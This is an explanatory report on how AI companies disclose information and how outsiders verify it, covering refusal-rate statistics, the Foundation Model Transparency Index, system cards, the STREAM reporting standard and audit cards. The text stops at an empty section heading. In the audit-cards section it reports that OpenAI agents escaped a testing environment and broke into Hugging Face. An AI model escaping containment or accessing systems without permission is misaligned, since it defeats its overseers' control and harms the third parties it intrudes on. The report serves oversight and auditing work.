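# Practical mechanisms for AI transparency: disclosure, secure testing and confidential audits

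## What transparency, disclosure and verification mean

AI transparency means that people outside an AI company can learn what they need to judge its systems and conduct. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because outsiders have few other ways to find out what those companies tested and how the tests went. Governments have asked for transparency in several forms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists a California law on public information about training data, similar duties under the European Union's AI Act, and the commitments that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. In Seoul, companies agreed to publish information and to share more detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments.

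"Transparency" has a narrow and a wide sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for information that a company releases to everyone, and notes that other writers also use it for what a company tells a regulator in private. The wide sense is more useful for comparing practical arrangements, since much of the difficulty lies in deciding who gets which information.

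Disclosure is a company's release of information, whether to the public, a regulator, a customer or an auditor. A company can disclose a great deal without producing transparency, if the recipients cannot use what they get or have no reason to believe it. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, against 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. (The researchers found the policymakers mostly through their own networks, so that last figure is rough.)

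### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a company publishes a claim that its model refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests. Publishing the claim is disclosure. The test behind it is an evaluation, which examines what a model can do or tends to do. Verification is checking whether the claim is true, using evidence the company does not control alone. For example, an outsider might send the same 1,000 requests again or recount the refusals from the original records. A third-party audit is broader, because an independent outsider examines the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. The auditor would check the 98% figure and also assess whether 98% was good enough, whether the company's own policy called for a harder test, and what the company did about the 20 requests the model did not refuse.

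From the bare statement a reader learns that the model refused 980 times and did something else 20 times. If the 1,000 requests were a random sample from some larger collection, the refusal rate for the whole collection probably lies between about 97% and 98.7%. That margin is the least of the reader's worries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate a descriptive statement, about what happened in one test, from an evaluative one, such as "this model is safe". To get from one to the other a reader has to know several things that the company has left out:

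- which requests the testers chose, and whether they asked bluntly or disguised the purpose;
- who or what judged the replies (a person, another AI model, or a simple program that looks for phrases like "I can't help");
- how the testers configured the model, including the standing instructions, or system prompt, that it received before each request;
- how many times they tried each request.

Two models can get the same score in a test with one attempt per request but differ greatly when someone tries repeatedly. If one model always answers 20 of the 1,000 requests and never answers the other 980, it scores 98%, and asking again changes nothing. If another model has a 2% chance of answering each request on each attempt, it also scores about 98%, but somebody who makes each request fifty times will get an answer to about 64% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this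 when they ran 100 malicious prompts at different temperatures (the setting that governs how random a model's replies are). The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the distribution of success across the prompts changed greatly.

What counts as a refusal is also a choice. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who might be planning a holiday show or building a bomb. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such users as much help as it safely can, whereas an older model might have declined. A strict count of refusals would mark a harmless answer as a failure. It would also give 100% to a model that refused everything, which is why Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the refusal rate on harmful requests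 with the rate at which a model answers harmless ones.

Companies publish figures like the 98%, usually with some of the missing context. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's usage policy, plus or minus 0.29 points. It also states that the testers worked only in English, judged a single reply to a single message, and had replaced a few of the prompts since the previous model. These details make the figure much more informative than the bare claim, but some people who might rely on it would need more.

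A customer who builds a product on the model needs the rate for that product's configuration. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. The customer also needs to know how often the model refuses legitimate questions, and needs failures broken down by topic because an average does not show where they occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 attributes a slight drop in the model's harmless response rate mainly to requests about illegal substances, which would matter to a pharmacy but probably not to a travel agent.

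A regulator has to compare companies with one another and models with their predecessors, so it needs to know that the test stayed the same. Tests often change, however. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 97.84%, about 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6, but between the two tests Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split another category and merged two others. The regulator would also want to know what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, which requires a separate test on a version without safeguards.

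The auditor needs the most information: the requests, the full replies, the grading rule, proof of which version the company tested, and a list of the tests that the company ran but did not report. The auditor needs that list because published results can all be accurate and still give a wrong impression. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that one frontier lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then published the top scorer.

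### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Publishing everything the auditor needs would solve most of these problems but create several worse ones. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what each side of an outside test has reason to hide. With some additions, the list comes down to five legitimate reasons for secrecy, each of which justifies less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest.

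Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for withholding information about a model. They include its architecture, the methods and data used to train it, and the way it generates its answers. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in such methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor who learned them would save a significant amount of money. This is a reason to keep these details secret, but not much of a reason to withhold the result of a refusal test.

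Theft of the model is a separate concern. A model consists of its weights, typically billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and train it to stop refusing requests. The company therefore has reason to guard the weights and anything a thief could use to reconstruct them. Outsiders can still send the model requests and read its replies without having the weights.

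Some of the material is itself hazardous. A reader may learn something from a well-made request about a nerve agent, and may learn a lot more from the 20 replies that got past the safeguards. A detailed description of the safeguards also helps anyone who wants to get around them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they expect people to misuse models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

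Users' privacy covers personal information in training data and conversation records. Data protection law may forbid a company from handing over this information. Privacy would be a concern for the 98% claim if the company had taken its 1,000 requests from real users.

The last legitimate reason for secrecy is to protect the test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. If the questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the score rises without a matching gain in ability. The testing company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its questions private for this reason. Outside testers may need to hide their method from the developer as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised an official emissions test from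 inputs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked. They think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen could not have done this without knowing the test procedure so closely. An AI developer usually knows when somebody is testing its model, so it wouldn't need software to detect the test.

Companies also have other motives for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues mention that opacity can be a defence against copyright claims or charges of mishandling data, and that companies may be tempted to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. In these cases, the company fears being judged on accurate information. A rough way to distinguish this fear from other worries is to imagine a reader who has sworn secrecy and cannot copy anything. Most of the worry about trade secrets, weights and hazardous text would go away, but the worry about embarrassment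 would remain because the company fears the reader's own opinion.

It is not always clear what a company can legitimately keep secret. The topics of the 20 failures are a borderline case, because both a regulator and an attacker would want to know where the safeguards are weak. But the company in the example would struggle to justify hiding how many times its testers tried each request or which version of the model they used. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about how the model works.

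### Structured transparency

Each recipient needs some facts, but the company (or the tester) has good reason to protect other, closely related ones. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in general terms in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. By their definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. Much older examples than computers include a secret ballot, which lets the public learn the total without learning how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without seeing what is in it.

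Three obstacles make this hard. The copy problem is that a person who receives information can pass it on. The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one fact credibly without sharing others. For example, drivers who prove their age with a licence also reveal their name and address. A trusted third party can get around both problems, but somebody then has to oversee that party, which now knows more than anyone else. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applied the framework to AI and added the edit problem, which is that whoever stores information can alter it before sending it on.

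Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts and illustrate them with a letter. All five are relevant to the 98% claim, especially if an outsider wrote the 1,000 requests.

*Input privacy* is the ability to process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. Here the inputs are the company's model weights and the outsider's test requests, and ideally neither side sees the other's. Usually the outsider sends requests to the company's own servers, which keeps the weights private but means the company can record the requests. One way to prevent this is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

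*Output privacy* means that nobody can infer the inputs from the result. In the letter, it corresponds to leaving sensitive details out of the text. A result such as "980 out of 1,000" is about as safe as possible. A table by topic is riskier, because if only one request concerned a certain poison and the model answered it, a reader could learn from the table what to ask. Publishing all the replies would reveal most of the requests.

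*Input verification* lets the recipient confirm where the inputs came from. For the 98% claim, the recipient wants to know that the company tested the model it sells and used the 1,000 requests it agreed to use, without swapping in milder ones. A common tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the hash is always 64 characters long, however big the file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to construct a second file that matches. The company can therefore publish the hash of its request file before the test and keep the file secret. If outsiders might guess the contents, the company first adds a long random number to the file so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing it. An auditor who later receives the file calculates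 the hash again, and if the two match, it is the same file. A match doesn't show whether the requests were any good, and a matching hash of the model's weights doesn't prove that customers' questions go to those weights.

*Output verification* is the ability to check the processing that produced a result. Somebody has to confirm that the testers ran all 1,000 requests, applied the stated grading rule and got a result of 980. Bluemke and colleagues describe this as showing that the model's owner did not alter the evaluation code.

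*Flow governance* concerns who can change the arrangement. Trask and colleagues compare it to shipping the letter in a safe with a combination that only the recipient knows. The company and the outsider might agree that nobody opens the file of 20 dangerous replies unless both consent, and that neither can block publication of the total. Without such a rule, the company could withhold a result it disliked.

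Verification and privacy conflict, since the simplest way to check anything is to look at all of it. Trask and colleagues argue that newer cryptographic and hardware tools make the conflict less severe than it seems, although they concede that the copy problem "can never truly be solved". They also warn that an ideal flow of information is always ideal for somebody, and that a system's designers may want different things from the people it affects. Chouldechova and colleagues' argument implies a further limit, which is that a company could satisfy all five parts perfectly with 1,000 badly chosen requests. The resulting number would be well verified but would provide very little information about safety.

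### Four questions for any mechanism

Reporting forms, disclosure laws, secret test sets, cryptographic proofs and audits look very different, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Who tells what to whom?
2. Can the recipient check it?
3. What does it expose?
4. What does it cost?

A company that publishes only the 98% figure gives everyone a number that nobody can check. This exposes almost nothing else, and it costs next to nothing once the company has run the test. Making a claim easier to check tends to expose more information and cost more. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to become more expensive and take longer as the auditor accepts less on trust. They also point out that if only some companies submit to checks, the careful ones pay for them while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

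## Why calls for transparency have produced little usable disclosure

AI companies still disclose little of what an outsider would need to check a claim like the 98% refusal rate. The most systematic evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published three times since October 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people adapt to many uses.) The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies.

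### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would earn the point and a sample answer.

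The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports on their flagship models. For the other six, the team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then see its scores and respond, and the final scores averaged 9.7 points higher than the initial ones. The researchers judged whether each answer was specific enough but had no step for checking whether it was true, so a high score is evidence that a company disclosed information, but not that anyone verified it.

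IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. The best-known American developers scored well below them: Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. Scores were also low for how much people use the models and for what (25%), computing power (26%), and which products and customers depend on the models (29%). Ten of the 13 gave no information about the environmental impact of building their models. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build.

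The testing results matter most for verification. Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM made its tests repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not rule out that the models had been trained on those questions.

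### How much of the fall is real

The three editions differ in more than their averages:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Only nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and their average fell by about 5 or 6 points, from roughly 55 to 49. The rest of the 17-point drop comes from the companies that joined or left. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 in 2025, while the five that left had averaged a little over 60 in 2024 and included that year's top scorer.

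Even the 5 or 6 points are hard to interpret, because the team made several questions stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Scores also depend on who writes the report. Companies that write their own score about twice as high as those that don't, partly because they use the report to publish things that no search would have found. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The same effect exaggerated the improvement in 2024, when the team first asked companies for reports and they released new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

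The six companies in all three editions scored about 7 points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, but the changes varied widely by company. AI21 Labs gained 41 points, while Meta lost 23.

Some companies clearly gave less information than before in answer to the same question. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its commitments. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the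 companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. One company declined because its staff were too busy, and another because it did not consider itself an AI developer.

The December 2025 edition of the index appears to be the latest. The nearest thing to an update is *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. It covers 13 developers but grades their progress in words, so its results can't extend the index's series. It finds that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Training data also remains obscure, even for models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases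 and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The argument for disclosure, step by step

People who call for transparency usually hope for four things to happen in order:

1. A company publishes the information.
2. Somebody reads and understands it.
3. That person can act on it.
4. The company changes its behaviour in response.

Governments have relied on this sequence for decades, for example in nutrition labels and company accounts. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung) calls such policies "targeted transparency" because the government compels disclosure to achieve a specific aim, such as reducing obesity by putting calorie counts on menus. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 18 policies in the United States and elsewhere and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive.

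In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in three American states and surveyed research on whether such rules work. They concluded that mandated disclosure inherently fails because it needs too many unlikely successes in a row. For example, if each of the four steps had an independent 70% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about 24% of the time.

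Companies often do not disclose information, and some of their reasons are better than others. Anthropic answered 27 of the index's 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that a competitor could combine the amount of computing power used in training with other facts to work out how Google builds its models. Wan and colleagues add that, copyright claims aside, a company that publishes evidence of risks may help people who later sue it.

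Wan and colleagues think that companies can mostly choose whether to disclose, since IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score shows that full disclosure is possible for some businesses, but IBM put the cost of building its model at only $10 million, and a frontier developer has more to lose by revealing its methods. It is harder to see what OpenAI protected by withholding the name of a computing provider it had named a year earlier.

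Companies can also publish a lot while leaving out the bad news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which companies use to report significant events to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Some of this is to be expected, because companies describe most of their risks in their annual reports.

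People may not read or understand what companies disclose. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main examples are loan terms, medical consent forms and contracts, where people face an unfamiliar decision and a lot of technical text. Most chatbot users who open a system card are in a similar position. Even specialists struggle to find everything. Wan and colleagues looked for information on 100 indicators per company, and their AI agent found information they had missed on an average of 13. The agent also missed information the researchers had found on about eight indicators per company, and some of what it retrieved was irrelevant. AI may therefore make scattered disclosures easier to use, but an expert still has to check the results.

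Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a disclosure that people can act on. A policy brief from Harvard's Taubman Center describes the system that Los Angeles County adopted in 1997, in which each restaurant displays an A, B or C in its front window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. A diner sees the grade when choosing where to eat and can easily go elsewhere, but an office worker usually can't switch away from an AI system that their employer has chosen. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue more broadly that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that revealing a problem achieves little if nobody has the power to do anything about it.

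Business customers have more of that power, and companies that sell mainly to them seem to disclose more. In the 2025 index, the four such companies averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so has reason to ask about training data and safeguards before it buys. The evidence is weak because the group has only four companies. One of them, Amazon, scored 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

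A company may respond to a grade by improving the grade without improving what it is supposed to measure. Restaurant grading illustrates this too. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who now sits on the index's advisory board, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Ho's article *Fudging the Nudge* warns that New York's grades may give diners a false sense of certainty. The index could have a similar effect if readers took it for a safety rating. IBM's score of 95 measures how much IBM told the public about its model, and a company could earn the same score by fully describing a dangerous model.

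The case against disclosure has limits. One of the replies to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) objects that they overlook apparent successes such as fuel economy figures for cars, energy-efficiency labels and financial reporting by listed companies. The reply offers few measurements of how well these work, but it notes that a company that has to collect figures on its own performance may find and fix a problem before anyone outside reads them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also confine their argument to standard information that a law forces one party to give another, typically an inexperienced one. Their argument is therefore strong against expecting ordinary users to supervise AI companies by reading system cards, but much weaker against giving detailed information to a regulator or a specialist who knows what to look for.

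### Disclosure for a particular reader

If disclosure fails mainly because it reaches people who cannot use it, a natural remedy is to start with who will read it and what decision it should inform. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July for companies that develop or use AI, takes this approach. Companies would apply the rules they already follow in financial and sustainability reports, not a new standard, and the draft suggests what to say about AI under four headings: governance, strategy, management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets.

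The central test is materiality, a term from accounting. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably affect the decisions of a report's main readers. For investors, this means information relevant to the company's finances, while for civil society groups, governments and academics it means effects on people, society and the environment. Under the draft, companies should leave out anything immaterial, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. A long description of internal committees would probably fail the test, but the share of revenue from high-risk uses, such as defence or hiring decisions, might well pass.

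The draft also matches eight kinds of report to six audiences. Four of them show how much the audiences differ:

| Report | Investors | Civil society and labour | Regulators | Business customers and developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
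| Voluntary AI reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited | Relevant |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

"Primary" means that the audience uses the report widely, "relevant" means that it often uses the report, and "limited" means that some of its members may use it. These ratings are Partnership on AI's general judgement, and the table has no column for individual users. Leaving them out is consistent with what Ben-Shahar and Schneider found about lay readers, but it is in tension with Fung and colleagues' conclusion that successful policies must focus above all on the needs of ordinary citizens.

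Some companies already publish with particular readers in mind. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, give the example of Anthropic's reports on malicious use of its models, which are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. The September 2026 report described a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A security team can do something with a case like that, whereas an investor would probably learn more from a statement of the company's legal exposure. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.)

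The weakness of a materiality test is that companies apply it to themselves. A company that would rather not discuss a risk can decide that it is immaterial, and an outsider who has never heard of the risk cannot object. It is also unclear whether anyone will make companies follow the advice. When an SEC advisory committee recommended guidelines on AI disclosure in December 2025, the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, replied that investors could rely on the agency's existing rules, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). Partnership on AI agrees that no new standard is necessary but thinks companies need guidance in applying the existing ones. Its draft is still open for testing, so there is no evidence yet that it changes what companies publish or what readers decide.

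### Whether publication can earn trust

Even a well-designed report can be false, and Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone cannot show whether a frontier developer deserves trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The index supports them on at least one point, since outsiders could repeat the capability tests of only two of 13 companies. Readers mostly have to take the other companies' results on faith, however clearly the companies present them. Publishing unusable material may also do harm. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, warns that failed transparency undermines trust in institutions, as when people who have learned to disregard government alerts ignore an accurate one.

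Partnership on AI's report on foundation model impacts notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information privately to governments and other parties. It argues that private disclosure alone cannot build trust either, because the public never sees the results. Public and private disclosure can be combined, as they are in financial reporting. Listed companies publish their accounts after an outside accountant has examined their private records and certified the result. The reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review counts this among the more successful forms of mandated disclosure and says that it probably reduces fraud without eliminating it.

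## Standard forms for reporting on models and tests

Reports on AI models have no common layout, unlike company accounts, which investors can compare partly because they list the same items under the same headings. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several forms with fixed fields that a company either fills in or visibly leaves blank. No law requires companies to use the researchers' forms, but the European Union's Model Documentation Form helps companies meet a legal duty.

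### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. It gives a model's basic details, test results and other information relevant to risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely adopted format of its kind. The big AI companies now publish much longer versions, usually called "system cards". Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

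A card may cover more than one product. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra ones that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so readers can infer little about one version from the other's refusal rate.

Most of a card covers tests run before release and what the company concluded from them. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The opening safety overview in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own risk policy. Cards contain much less about how companies build their models. *Behold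 Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the June Claude models as undisclosed.

Readers may have to search to find out exactly what a company tested. In an August 2026 update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran all its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way. The GPT-5.5 card mostly presents that model's safety results as a guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI tested separately only in certain cases. Both statements are useful, but a reader who goes straight to the results could miss them.

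Cards also change after publication. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic corrected several figures that named the wrong model. It also corrected the effort setting reported for Fable 5's best result on one test. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and updates for the GPT-6 family as separate documents, so someone comparing versions may have to read several.

### Why the number of attempts matters

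Leaving out a single field, such as the number of attempts allowed, can make a score meaningless. Suppose a company's model has a 40% chance of succeeding at a difficult task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%, so it has about a 98.3% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The company could truthfully publish either 40% or 98.3% as the model's success rate.

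Conversely, if 40% is the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, the chance on a single attempt is about 6.2%. A score of 40% reported without the number of attempts could therefore describe two models, one of which succeeds more than six times as often per attempt as the other.

The right score to report depends on the use. A programmer who can quickly check whether code works may be happy to try eight times and keep the version that runs, but a patient with a medical question may have no way to tell which of eight answers is right. For dangerous abilities, McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm.

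Reporting the number of attempts may not be enough either, because attempts aren't always independent. One model may fail at the same tasks every time while another fails at random, as with the two models that both refused 98% of requests. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* solves this by recording each attempt separately. In its example, a model answers one question correctly on two of three tries and a second question on one of three. A reader can work out that the model was right on 50% of tries and got each question right at least once.

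### STREAM, field by field

STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version, from August 2025, covers only benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups, although some apply only to certain kinds of test. A report earns half a point on a criterion for giving the minimum information and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest.

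The first group of criteria connects the test to a threat. The company describes who might misuse the model, what they might try to do and which of the model's abilities would help them. It states what score would suggest that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose that score before running the test. It also provides at least one sample question and answer.

The company then reports the number of test questions, the format of the answers and the source of the answer key. If people marked the answers, it reports their qualifications, how often they agreed with each other and whether they knew which answers came from the model. If another AI model marked them, the company identifies that model and states whether anyone compared its marks with a human expert's.

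The third group covers how the testers set up the model. The report specifies the version, the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them. It also describes how the testers prompted the model, which tools it had (such as web search) and whether the testers took the best of several answers. Full credit requires much more detail on all of this, plus the limits on time or length and settings such as the temperature. These details matter because a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

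Results need a margin of error, the number of full test runs, and scores under other conditions. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example in which a model averages 47.3% over five ordinary runs. It scores 63.7% with extra supporting software, higher limits and the best of five answers.

A reader also needs something to compare the score with, preferably the performance of human experts. The company reports how many experts took the test, what they specialised in, how it recruited them, how long they had, what they could look up and how it motivated them. If it has no human baseline, it explains why and offers another comparison.

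The last group connects the results to the company's conclusion about risk. The company states which evidence mattered most, what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it had registered this interpretation with anyone beforehand. It predicts how much better the model might do within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. It also reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they seriously disagreed.

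In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before the standard, so low scores reflect normal practice at the time rather than broken promises. On 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report gave the minimum information or more for at least one test. Reporting on any single test was usually less complete. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report did so for at most 11 of 23 criteria on any test, and the Gemini report for at most 5 of 19.

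None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Three reports from one season are too few to judge the quality of current system cards, but two of Reed and colleagues' cases show what readers can miss when a field is missing or unexplained.

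A report should explain how a test's format could affect the result, as a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, shows. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, which would explain why it showed no improvement. This isn't evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had stated which version it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

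In the other case, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect, since the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, but it gives a much clearer idea of the model's ability than knowing that it beat its predecessor.

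### When a complete form misleads

Some fields call for information that a company should not publish, such as a sample question about biological weapons. STREAM lets the company black out the name of the pathogen and the dangerous steps, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The company can also leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. It still gets credit for the field if that party publishes a statement about what it saw, but the public has to trust that party.

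Selective reporting is harder to deal with. A company could run ten tests of a model's knowledge of chemistry, publish the four with the most reassuring results, and accurately fill in every field for those four. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply with STREAM even if the tests are "highly flawed", provided that it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws. In this case, outsiders wouldn't know that the other six tests existed. For full credit, a company has to mention other important evidence, but it decides what is important. A list of all planned tests, given to an outsider in advance, would reveal the omission, but STREAM has no field for such a list.

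### Audit cards

Readers also need to know about the testers, particularly when a company presents them as independent. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form with six headings: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Under each heading, the auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

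A recent investigation shows what such a card might contain. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A reader who knows about these limits will be more careful about concluding that something did not happen because the researchers did not find it, though the limits do not make their findings wrong.

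Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by AI companies and some by outside testers, giving each heading 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the selection and payment of testers. No report stated what changes to the model would make its findings out of date. The scores measure only openness, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it. Staufer and colleagues also concede that filling in a card does not prove its information is true.

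### Formats that computers can read

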